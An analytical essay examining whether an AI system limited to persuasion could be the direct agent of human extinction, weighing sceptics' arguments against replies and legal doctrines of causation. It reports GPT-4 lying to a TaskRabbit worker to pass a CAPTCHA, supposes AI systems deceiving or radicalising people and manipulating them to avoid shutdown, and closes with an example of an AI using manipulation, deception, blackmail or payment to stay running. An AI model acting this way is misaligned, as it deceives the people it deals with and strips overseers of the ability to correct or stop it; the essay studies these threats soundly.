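# Could an AI System That Can Only Persuade Be the Direct Agent of Human Extinction?

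## The question and the argument behind it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software built around a trained model, together with any tools its operators give it. The model is a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Language models, which run today's chatbots, take in text and produce more text, a fragment at a time. The effect of that output depends on where it goes. Text on a screen does nothing until somebody reads it. Computer code can change files, send messages or move money once another program runs it. Text in an agreed format can also trigger a tool, such as a web search, an email account, a payment system or a factory machine. Engineers call a system an agent when it chooses its own steps towards a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

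In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it. A common response is that a computer program has no hands, so it can kill on a large scale only if people do what it suggests or somebody puts dangerous machines under its control. Either way, on this view, someone or something else does the killing. The hardest case for both sides is a system that can only persuade. It controls no weapon, factory or laboratory, and can act only by communicating with people and so changing what they believe, want or do.

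Extinction means the death of every human being, which is a far stricter condition than mass death. An event that killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion or so people would still leave about 80 million alive. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its own future, so billions of people could survive one. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides of the debate often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They note that philosophers such as Toby Ord use the broader sense, but propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, since most of the debate is about extinction.

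### Five premises

The sceptics' case circulates in essays, interviews and comment threads, usually one piece at a time, and it has no accepted name. "Intermediary argument" suits it, because everything turns on the people and machines that stand between a program's output and a death. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Software affects the world only through its outputs.
2. Those outputs kill on a large scale only if people act on them or machines carry them out.
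3. People act by their own choice, and too few of them would choose acts that end humanity.
4. Machines answer to an AI system only if people connect them, and people can refuse the connection or cut it.
5. Even mass killing falls short of extinction.

Conclusion: an AI system cannot be the direct agent of human extinction.

The direct agent of an outcome is, roughly, the one who brought it about themselves. Law and philosophy have several tests for this, which sometimes give different results.

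Premises 1 and 2 are so general that they are very hard to deny but prove little, since similar claims are true of humans. A human brain affects the world only through signals to muscles. A general who orders a bombardment produces only words, yet nobody concludes that the general is harmless or that only the gunners are responsible for the deaths.

Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the other three premises. Premise 3 makes two claims. The first is that a person who receives a suggestion is free to refuse to act on it. The second is that not enough people would agree to end the world. The second claim is surely right about people who know what they are choosing. It is less obviously right about people who do not, such as a courier who chooses to deliver a parcel without choosing what is in it.

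A weakness of premise 4 is that people who can refuse or cut a connection may not do so. They are the same people whose choices premise 3 describes. If a system could persuade the operator of a dangerous machine to connect it, the physical safeguard would fail because the operator's judgement had failed. Human judgement and physical disconnection are separate defences against a hostile system that is bad at persuading, but nearly the same defence against one that is very good at it.

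Unlike the other premises, premise 5 could be true even if persuasion turned out to be enormously powerful, because a persuader might bring on a terrible war and still leave survivors. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined how hard it would be to kill everyone.

### Who holds which premise

The fullest version of the case is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. Three of the four are AI researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the other is an AI researcher at Google. They grant for the sake of argument that somebody will one day build a superintelligence, a system better than people at almost any cognitive task. They then identify three ways one species has wiped out another: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its climate or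 habitat until it can no longer live there. They argue that none of these fits AI.

People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence that killed them would lose resources it depends on. Richards and colleagues expect it to see this and to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. That would change only if mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and the rest all ran without human labour, which they regard as a distant prospect. They also write that "AI cannot physically hunt us." It could kill great numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over. On the climate, they say that AI produces a tiny share of total emissions and that people have to build the data centres. Every route to extinction therefore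 passes through what they call checkpoints, points where people can see the danger growing and stop it.

This argument supports premise 4 in detail, but the essay's support for premise 3 is much thinner. Richards and colleagues raise the obvious objection that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building the power plants or deploying the weapons on its behalf. They propose treating manipulation as companies treat phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords, by teaching people to recognise it and building software that catches it. They add that guessing at the tactics of a superintelligence yields no concrete safeguards. That may be sensible advice about where to spend money this year, but it does not address whether the manipulation would succeed. Phishing is also an awkward model for a defence that might have to hold every time, because people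 still fall for it despite all the training.

The survey of past extinctions by Richards and colleagues also supports less than it seems to. The essay concludes that AI acting on its own cannot cause human extinction "in any of the ways that extinctions have happened in the past". That conclusion covers only AI acting alone and only the ways species have died out before. No earlier species could talk another into anything, so the record provides no evidence about persuasion either way. The essay also cites the rapid spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, which altered the atmosphere and, many scientists believe, helped cause a mass extinction that took three quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that intelligence does not decide which species die out. It does support that point, but it also suggests that organisms can help cause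 a mass extinction without hunting or intending anything.

Much of the rest of the essay is about priorities. Richards and colleagues argue that governments and researchers have limited attention, and that a very unlikely disaster should not divert it from surveillance, disinformation and job losses merely because the disaster would be infinitely bad. They compare such a diversion to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however improbable, is too terrible to risk. Their argument is about policy, and it requires only that the probability of extinction be low. They describe extinction by a rogue superintelligence as "not an impossibility", and they accept that flawed and not especially clever AI could be implicated in the deaths of millions, for instance inside a nuclear strike system. They distinguish mass death from extinction, as premise 5 does, but do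 not argue that mass death could never lead to extinction.

In a 2019 passage quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, and answered with one half of premise 4: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Three years earlier Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had relied on the other half, the power to disconnect, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Pinker's answer works against a machine that somebody would have to design to end the world. It works much less well against one that its makers believe to be useful and safe, which is the kind most people worried about AI have in mind.

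Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, argued in 2023 that intelligence helps anyone who wants to take over the world, but "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure ...". A rogue AI would start with none of these, and few if any robots at the time could repair a power line or replace a failed server. In the discussion under his article, Lee responded to a scenario by Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes on AI risk, in which AI systems develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee supposed the AI had a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers, then asked what it would do next. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits with the right skills would work out what they were building, and some of them would report it. A factory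 on a remote island would have no port. Small secret workshops might make rifles, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

This is the best defence of premise 3 that any of these critics offers, because it explains why too few people would help. The people carrying out a big enough project are bound to discover its purpose. But Lee is describing a conquest by force of arms, and the defence is weaker against any plan that needs fewer people or looks innocent to those inside it. He also concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he cannot. His remedy was for people to keep control of the physical world, but in one reply in the same thread, someone who seems to be Lee grants that humanity may lack the "foresight and discipline" to do so.

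Andrew Ng wants to know how AI could cause human extinction. Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and teaches at Stanford. After the statement of May 2023, he wrote a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk?*, in which he expressed respect for some of the scientists who had signed. But Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’* quoted him as "struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". He then asked people who feared extinction how it might happen, but their answers did not persuade him. In his Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he maintained that AI is unlikely to cause extinction and complained that talk of it was frightening young people away from the field.

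Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a stronger claim related to premise 1, that AI models, even superintelligent ones, are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. But it also gives an example that shows why this is not very reassuring. Researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites, by hiring a person to solve it. They did not tell it how. The model pretended to be someone with poor eyesight to get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. It was following an instruction, but it came up with the lie itself. A system can therefore be a tool in the Brookings sense and still deceive a person whose help it needs to reach its goal.

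Schmidt is the only one of these people who clearly changed his mind. By 2023 he was telling a meeting of chief executives that AI does pose an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was worried about malicious use by people rather than a superintelligence acting for itself. Ng listened to the opposing arguments and kept his view. Pinker's remark dates from 2019, and the *Noema* essay and Lee's article from 2023. They are most safely read as opinions of those years, formed when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

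### The reply from persuasion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported that month, he gave the shortest reply to the intermediary argument. He said that machines much cleverer than people will be very good at manipulating them, and that a machine that can't pull levers itself "can certainly get us to pull levers". He added that a manipulator can invade a building in Washington without going there, evidently referring to the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

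Hinton made the same remark in an interview transcribed in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, where he also described how being manipulated might feel. A two-year-old asked to choose between peas and cauliflower will pick one, not realising that it could refuse both. The child makes a real choice, but between options that somebody else set. This challenges premise 3, which treats the fact that people choose for themselves as a barrier. In October 2023 Hinton also challenged premise 4, predicting that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they do not switch it off, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

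The Capitol attack shows that a speaker can cause violence at a distance through other people, so words can lead to physical harm even when the speaker can't act physically. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the crowd already trusted the politician it had come to hear, and Congress finished certifying the election before dawn the next day. Readers of Lee's article debated the example in the comments at Understanding AI. One took it as proof that humans are not a safe "air gap", the engineers' term for a physical break between a computer and anything it might damage. Another replied that such movements depend on true believers who draw each other in, and doubted that software could start one from scratch, but conceded that QAnon, a conspiracy movement that began on an anonymous forum, could easily have been started by a bot.

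The idea predates Hinton's version. According to Brookings, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that a superintelligence might end up "out-manipulating human leaders". The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* listed "social manipulation" among the "cognitive superpowers" a machine might use to gain power. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the objection that an AI has no body in a 2015 post titled "No Physical Substrate, No Problem". He gave a fuller answer in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of Bostrom's book for beginners.

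Alexander thinks it is misleading to picture AI as a brilliant nerd with no social sense. He argues that persuasion is a skill like any other, and sees no reason why a mind that surpasses people at mathematics would not also surpass them at charm. He then argues that something far more capable than humans should manage at least as much as humans have. Hitler took over a continent with oratory and a feel for his listeners' darkest prejudices. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, posted a design to an internet forum and became a billionaire.

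The form of the argument is good, but the examples do not quite support it. Hitler had a party, then a state, then an army, and millions of followers who expected to be on the winning side and to be alive afterwards. Nobody has ever had to recruit for a project whose success would kill the recruits, their children and everyone they had ever met. Hitler's career gives a lower bound on how much killing a persuader can set in motion, but premise 3 is about a different and much harder task of persuasion. That task would be easier if the recruits did not know the project's aim. Nakamoto's case shows that text alone can bring in a fortune, which seriously weakens the idea that a program without a body must stay poor. It does not show what the fortune could then do in the physical world, which is what Lee was asking.

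The *Superintelligence FAQ* is more convincing on the power to disconnect. If builders shut their superintelligence in a chamber deep in a cave, with no internet and only trained security experts to talk to, it might be safe, but it would be useless. Any output worth having is a channel to the outside world. A cure for cancer, for instance, would mean manufacturing a substance the system designed and injecting it into millions of people. Meanwhile, another team elsewhere would be building a second superintelligence. People can refuse to connect an AI system, but they have to go without whatever they wanted from it for as long as they refuse.

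Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints in the *Noema* essay into those that come before anyone has built a superintelligence and those that come after. The decision whether to build one is a real checkpoint, and people who fear extinction stress it as much as the sceptics do. The later checkpoints, such as withholding resources, keeping weapons out of reach and shutting the system down, seem much weaker to them, because a superintelligence by definition outdoes people in virtually every domain, including persuasion.

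Defining a superintelligence as better than any human at persuading does not show that it could get a given person to do a given thing. Even a perfect persuader may be unable to convince someone to accept their own death. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a general version of this objection in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on cognitive superpowers. He argued that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Whether persuasion has a ceiling, and how close the best human persuaders already come to it, are empirical questions, and neither Hinton's remark nor Alexander's lower bounds provide much evidence on them.

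### Two conclusions that travel together

People who use the intermediary argument tend to treat two conclusions as one. The first, that AI would not be the direct agent of extinction, is a conceptual claim about who counts as having done something. The second, that extinction through AI is unlikely or that people can prevent it, is a factual claim. The *Noema* essay's statement that AI "acting on its own" cannot cause extinction in the old ways mixes the two kinds of claim, because "on its own" is about agency and "cannot" is about what could happen.

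Neither conclusion implies the other. Suppose an AI system persuaded several governments to fight a war that killed everyone. A defender of the first conclusion could still maintain that humans had given every order and pressed every button. Now suppose an AI system could in principle take full control of machinery capable of killing everyone, but had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever gaining access to it. The system might then qualify as a possible direct agent of extinction, but the risk would be too small for any sane government to worry about.

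Anyone who wants reassurance needs the second conclusion, which is the one the sceptics mostly defend. Pinker and Lee argue that people can avoid the danger, Ng that it is remote, and Richards and colleagues argue both. Their case depends on whether helpers would notice, whether governments would hold back, and whether somebody would shut the system down in time. Evidence can make each of these more or less likely, but it cannot justify the step from "too few would" and "people can refuse" to the "cannot" in the argument's last line.

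The first conclusion has a different problem, which is that it is too easy to make true. Swoboda and colleagues show this for a neighbouring argument, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or gullibility. A defender of that argument can answer any counterexample by tracing the chain of decisions back to some careless person. The claim then holds for every harm that any technology has ever done, so it is no longer a claim about AI in particular. "A human being always stands in between" can be defended in the same way, since somebody built the system, somebody plugged it in and somebody listened to it.

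To avoid that, the argument needs a sixth premise, that someone who prompts another person's free choice is not the direct agent of the harm that results. Whether this is true does not depend on anything about software. Courts had to take a position on it long before computers existed, in cases where people hired killers, incited mobs, or sent a child to deliver a poisoned drink.

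## What makes someone the direct agent of a death

Premises 1 and 2 of the intermediary argument show only that any mass killing by an AI system would involve an intermediary, not that the last intermediary would be the direct agent of the deaths. A poisoner can be the direct agent of a death even though the poisoning requires a cup and someone willing to drink from it.

The argument relies on its sixth premise to show that an AI system acting through intermediaries is not the direct agent. The premise is that someone who prompts another person's free choice is not the direct agent of the harm that results. This is a respectable legal doctrine with many exceptions, but even if it is true, it covers only human intermediaries. Machines make no free choices, so the premise gives no reason to deny that an AI system in control of a weapon would be the direct agent of the deaths the weapon caused.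 For machines, the sceptic has to rely on premise 4, that people can refuse the connection, which is a claim about prevention and not about agency.

### Three tests of directness

Courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries start by asking whether the victim would have died anyway. *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this "but-for" test rules out very little. For example, oxygen in the air over England and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. In a death involving an AI system, the test would count the engineers, the chip-makers, the power company and the engineers' mathematics teachers as causes. Courts therefore add a further requirement, called proximate cause, to narrow the list. Three ways to narrow it are by nearness, control and free choice.

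By the test of nearness, the direct agent is whoever stands closest to the death in the physical chain of events. The idea goes back at least to Francis Bacon, and it has some merit because influence does seem to fade with distance. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for much of later history, but nobody now holds him responsible for that history. Nearness is still a bad way to decide who killed someone. In 1898 Cordelia Botkin mailed poisoned candy from California to a victim across the country, and neither the distance nor the postal workers in between made her any less the killer. Courts sometimes relied on nearness for other reasons. For a time, American law made a railway whose sparks burned down a whole town pay only for the houses the sparks had lit directly, and the open aim was to protect a young industry from ruin.

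Control belongs to whoever ran the plan, meaning the person who chose the outcome, picked the people and the means, and could have called it off. Under this test, a gang leader who never leaves home can be the direct agent of a murder. German courts and the International Criminal Court have both used versions of it. The international court's statute covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", which contradicts the sixth premise. English and American law partly supports the test through an old maxim that no harm is too remote if somebody intended it. The maxim has limits. Suppose a man suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink, and it does. The nephew wished for the death and played a part in it, but he had no real plan, and few people would say he had killed his uncle.

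The remaining test is whether somebody else's free and informed choice came between the suspect's act and the death. The sixth premise is a version of this test.

### The free-choice rule and its exceptions

The Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic statement of the rule in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Of the conditions necessary for a death, they counted only free, informed, voluntary human acts and freak coincidences of natural events as causes, and treated the rest as background. Such an act is the cause of a death only if no other such act or coincidence comes between it and the death.

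Moore illustrates the rule with the case of a man who sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the guard's death, even though he foresaw it and did most of what the explosion required.

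Lawyers say that the stranger's act "breaks the chain". In an earlier version (2005) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law*, Honoré explains that this is a metaphor, since nothing in the physical course of events stops. He draws the line there because people would otherwise have to share their successes and failures with everyone who had made them possible. A student's examination result would belong equally to her parents, her teacher, her doctor and whoever paid her grant. The rule also seems to match how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers found support in experimental psychology for the importance Hart and Honoré gave to human choice and abnormal events.

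*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a *Cambridge Law Journal* article, sets out the rule that a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting in concert. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, borrowed this formula from Hart and Honoré and endorsed it in *Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had handed a drug user a syringe of heroin, and the user injected himself and died. The judges decided that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision.

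Somebody who has been deceived is not making an informed choice. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent and treat them much like a tool. In the 1840 English case of *Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder, even though the death did not happen the way she had planned. Neither the nurse nor the boy knew what was in the bottle, and the boy was also too young to be held responsible.

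Coercion is another exception, because a person acting under threat does not choose freely. Moore's list of conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also excludes people acting out of legal duty or natural necessity, and people who cannot judge what they are doing because they are very young, insane or very drunk.

Another item on the list says that the later person breaks the chain only if they act "independently of any motive to so act supplied by the defendant". Read literally, this would remove persuasion from the rule's protection altogether, since persuaders supply motives. Honoré is more cautious, writing that people would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another has caused the other's act, but that advice and encouragement are only analogous to causes. So the two versions of the entry appear to differ over the case on which the sixth premise depends,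 in which a person hears an honest argument for killing, accepts it and kills.

Such a persuader seldom escapes punishment. Since 1861, English courts have been able to punish a person who procures a crime as if they had committed it themselves. On Hart and Honoré's view, the law needs this separate kind of responsibility because the persuader did not cause the death.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the assumption that an act must belong either to the person who does it or to the person who prompted it. He thought one person could cause another's voluntary act, and that it mattered how much pressure this took. If a trivial remark sets a man off, the man himself explains most of what he does, but if it takes enormous pressure to make him do something he would otherwise never have considered, the act also belongs to whoever applied the pressure. *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds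 that someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness, as a careful manipulator would, cannot offer as an excuse that the person was easy to provoke.

Two recent English cases fit Feinberg's view better than they fit the free-choice rule. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. He survived in constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. The decisions of the patient and his doctors were fully deliberate, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury could still find that the attacker had caused his death. The jury did not find that she had, and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

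In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim won his affection and then secretly drugged him for months to make him believe he was losing his mind and kill himself. When this failed, the man encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction even though the victim knew he was drinking whisky. It reasoned that he had not made an informed decision, because he did not know that his companion wanted him dead. *Novus Actus and Beyond* criticises this reasoning as strained and would rest the verdict on the months of manipulation instead. But if the court was right, a helper can know exactly what he is doing and still be an innocent agent, because he does not know its purpose. Many of the people an AI system might recruit would be in that position.

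### Killing by words in court

Field used drugs and drink as well as words. The American case closest to persuasion alone is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Conrad Roy, who was 18 and had depression and a history of suicide attempts, died by suicide in his truck in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and was not with him. According to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Carter, 481 Mass. 352 (2019)*, she had at first urged him to get help, but later messaged him repeatedly, pressing him to go through with it. They were in contact by phone on the day he died. She later told a friend that he had got out of the truck and that she had told him to get back in.

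Prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter. In 2016 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed the case to go ahead, finding probable cause to believe that the "coercive quality" of her words had overwhelmed Roy's will, and in 2019 it upheld her conviction. The judges treated her persuasion as having turned into something like coercion, which brought it under an existing exception. They did not hold that persuading someone is the same as causing what they do. Carter's lawyers complained that the court had given no criteria for deciding when encouraging a suicide is a crime, and they had a point, because no obvious line separates very strong persuasion from coercion.

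*Carter* shows that a person who contributes only words, from a distance, can be criminally responsible for a death. It is weak support for anything broader, because Roy was already close to suicide, he and Carter had been in touch for a long time, and her instruction reached him at the decisive moment. A persuader working on healthy adults who had never thought of killing anybody would be in a very different position.

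The Rwandan case concerned words addressed to a whole country. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had founded the radio station RTLM, which broadcast calls to kill Tutsi during the 1994 genocide, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a United Nations court, tried the three men together in the Media case. In 2003 the trial judges convicted them of genocide, conspiracy, incitement, persecution and extermination. The judges acquitted them of murder, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*. In 2007 the appeal judges quashed most of the convictions but left the men with long sentences, including 32 years for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze.

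Nahimana and Ngeze remained guilty of "direct and public incitement to commit genocide". Here "direct" describes the message rather than the causal route. The speech must itself call for genocide in terms that its audience will understand, and stirring up hatred that may lead to genocide is not enough. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group that intervened in the appeal, argues in *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* that the trial judges blurred this distinction and the appeal judges restored it.

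IRMCT's *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a page in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, lists two elements of the offence: direct and public incitement, and the speaker's intent that others commit genocide. The crime is complete once the words are public, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone acted on them or died as a result. Researchers have tried to measure how many deaths the broadcasts caused, but that is a separate question. Instigation, another ground of liability in the tribunal's statute, does require that the words contributed to the crime.

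The Media case is therefore weaker evidence about direct agency than it seems. It shows that international law treats some speech as dangerous enough to punish even if no one acts on it. It does not establish that a broadcaster is the direct agent of the deaths that follow, and the judges did not have to decide that to convict for incitement.

### The tests applied to five cases

Suppose an AI system does one of five things. It uses a forged record to convince a pharmacist that a lethal medicine is safe for a patient. It talks to a lonely man for months until he becomes a zealot and kills. It pays a courier to deliver a dangerous parcel without telling him what is inside. It steers an armed drone at a target it has chosen. Or it answers a factual question from a terrorist who already has a plan.

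| What the AI system does | Is it nearest in the physical chain? | Does it control the plan? | Is the chain clear of anyone else's free and informed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives a pharmacist | No | Yes | Yes, because the pharmacist does not know |
| Converts a zealot | No | Only if it set out to produce a killing | No on Hart and Honoré's rule, but disputed |
| Pays a courier | No | Yes | Yes, unless the courier knows or guesses |
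| Steers a drone | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves the strike |
| Answers a terrorist's question | No | No | No |

The drone passes every test. People had to build, arm and connect it, but they did so beforehand, and under the free-choice rule only a later act can break the causal chain. This is a general difficulty for anyone who uses premise 4 to show that an AI system could not be the direct agent. A person who has to approve each strike stands between the system and its victims, but someone who only connected the system to a machine does not, though they may share the blame for what follows.

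The case of the terrorist who asks the system a question is just as clear, but here the direct agent is the terrorist, not the system. The terrorist chose the aim, made the plan and carried it out, while the system supplied information, roughly as a reference book does. The system may still have been badly wrong to answer.

The pharmacist and the courier fail only the nearness test, which is the least reliable one. The courier's payment makes little difference. If he knows what he is carrying, he is a hired killer and his choice counts as his own. If he does not know, he is in the same position as the nurse in *Michael*.

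The zealot is the hard case, which no single test settles. Hart and Honoré would say that the zealot killed and that the system encouraged him. For Feinberg, the answer would depend on how much it took to change him. On the control test, it depends on whether the system was trying to produce a killer or only argued for a cause that he then decided to kill for.

Premise 3, that too few people would knowingly help to end humanity, is very plausible. But if it is true, a successful plan would have to rely mostly on people who did not know what they were helping with. Those people would be innocent agents, whose acts do not break the causal chain. So the more confident a sceptic is in premise 3, the less useful premise 6 becomes, because it applies to informed and willing helpers, who would mostly not exist.

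Helpers can also know only part of the truth. A soldier who fires a missile in a war that an AI system provoked knows that he is killing thousands of people, but not that he is helping to kill everyone. He is clearly a direct agent of the deaths he intended. It is less clear whether the extinction as a whole would be his doing, his government's or the system's, and no court has decided a comparable case.

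### Agents and instruments

All of this assumes that an AI system can be an agent. Honoré writes in the 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that legal responsibility attaches only to human beings and to "juristic persons" such as companies and states. An animal, a vehicle or a fire can do harm, but somebody else has to answer for it. A court dealing with the case of the deceived pharmacist would look behind the AI system for a person or a company to hold responsible, and might find only a developer who had not intended the harm.

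This is a weak reason for a sceptic to conclude that AI is never the direct agent of anything. The same reasoning would apply to the drone as much as to the pharmacist, so whether there were intermediaries would make no difference. It would also depend on a rule that legislatures could change, as they did when they made companies legal persons.

Legal status aside, a system seems to need at least some goals and some ability to plan before it makes sense to treat it as more than an instrument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a system with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, among which he includes persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents reasonably accurately what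 it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith uses these properties to identify dangerous systems, not to define agency, but a system would need roughly the same planning and awareness to pass the control test.

Suppose a chatbot mistakenly tells a pharmacist that a lethal medicine is safe, and a patient dies. The chatbot looks like a faulty instrument, because it had no plan and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If it had instead lied because it predicted that the lie would kill the patient, and the death served a goal it was pursuing, it would look much more like a poisoner, even though the false sentence might be identical and the patient would die in the same way.

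There may be no sharp line between these extremes. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile rather than a yes-or-no property. Systems can differ in how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. A system that could only persuade might score high on planning and low on direct effect. On this approach, the question of whether a system is an agent has no single answer, and presumably neither does the question of whether it is the direct agent of a death.

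None of these criteria requires consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from human-like conscious intention and says that the first can do damage without the second. It also separates three things that are easily confused: what a system's training rewarded, what its users told it to do, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. Because these can differ, it is hard to establish anything like the intent that the Media case required. Even if everyone agreed that an AI system could have the relevant kind of goal, they might disagree about which goal it had.

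Catastrophe may not require an AI system to be an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harm that a system causes through its own decisions from harm that it enables. When a system enables harm, a person supplies the aim and the system does exactly as it is told, which makes that person much more dangerous. They also describe failures of whole organisations, in which developers, managers, operators and regulators each make decisions that look reasonable, but nobody is in a position to see their combined effect.

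If a person used a sufficiently capable AI system to kill everyone, that person would be the direct agent and the system would be the weapon. If an organisation caused extinction by accident, perhaps nobody would be the direct agent. In both cases, the sceptic would be right that the AI system was not the direct agent.

### Human frailty and the sceptic's best reply

Swoboda and colleagues describe a related argument that finds reassurance in the human role, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human limitations, such as ignorance, bias, selfishness or institutional failings. Reducing those limitations would therefore reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

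A defender can protect the opening step from any counterexample by tracing the decisions back to some human failing, but this makes the step trivial. Swoboda and colleagues imagine careful researchers working independently, whose results prove dangerous when somebody combines them. Calling their lack of coordination a frailty saves the step at that same expense. To make the step useful, the defender has to name the frailties that matter for AI and explain how to correct them, which requires studying the scenarios the argument was meant to set aside.

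They add that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly, which is not how people have usually learned to manage a technology, and that the limitations may be impossible to correct well enough. Experts as prominent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who is sceptical of existential risk, disagree so widely about AI that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

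The sceptic would do better to give up the claim about agency and argue that the intermediaries still matter. Whether the pharmacist's act "breaks the chain" is a question about blame. Honoré's point that the break is only a metaphor helps the sceptic, because an innocent agent can still physically stop the killing. The pharmacist can ring the doctor, and the courier can refuse a parcel from a sender he cannot identify. A plan that needs people to carry it out can fail at each of them, so a society that wants to prevent it can put checks there.

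This is a good reply, especially for some of the cases in which the AI system is most clearly the direct agent. A deceived person needs only a true piece of information to stop, so a second signature or an independent record might be enough to save the patient. The zealot is much harder to stop because he already knows what he is doing and wants to do it. Yet under Hart and Honoré's rule, his free choice would mean that the AI system did not cause the deaths. Direct agency is therefore a poor guide to danger, because deaths can be harder to prevent when the AI system is not their direct agent.

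Checks on deceived people can fail too. Ringing the doctor will not save the patient if the system has already persuaded the doctor.

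## What persuasion is and whether it has a limit

Whether a system could persuade the doctor as well as the pharmacist depends on what communication can do to people and on what counts as persuasion. In the broad sense, persuasion includes methods that most people would judge very differently. Suppose an engineer is due to switch off an AI system at midnight, and the system is trying to get her to leave it running. If it truthfully showed her that stopping now would waste a week's calculations, that would be persuasion by argument. If it worked on her grief for a dead brother until switching anything off felt like another loss, that would be manipulation, because it would bypass her judgement instead of giving her reasons. Falsely telling her that her manager had approved leaving the system on would be deception. Threatening to show her husband her private messages would be coercion, and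 offering her $5,000 would be payment.

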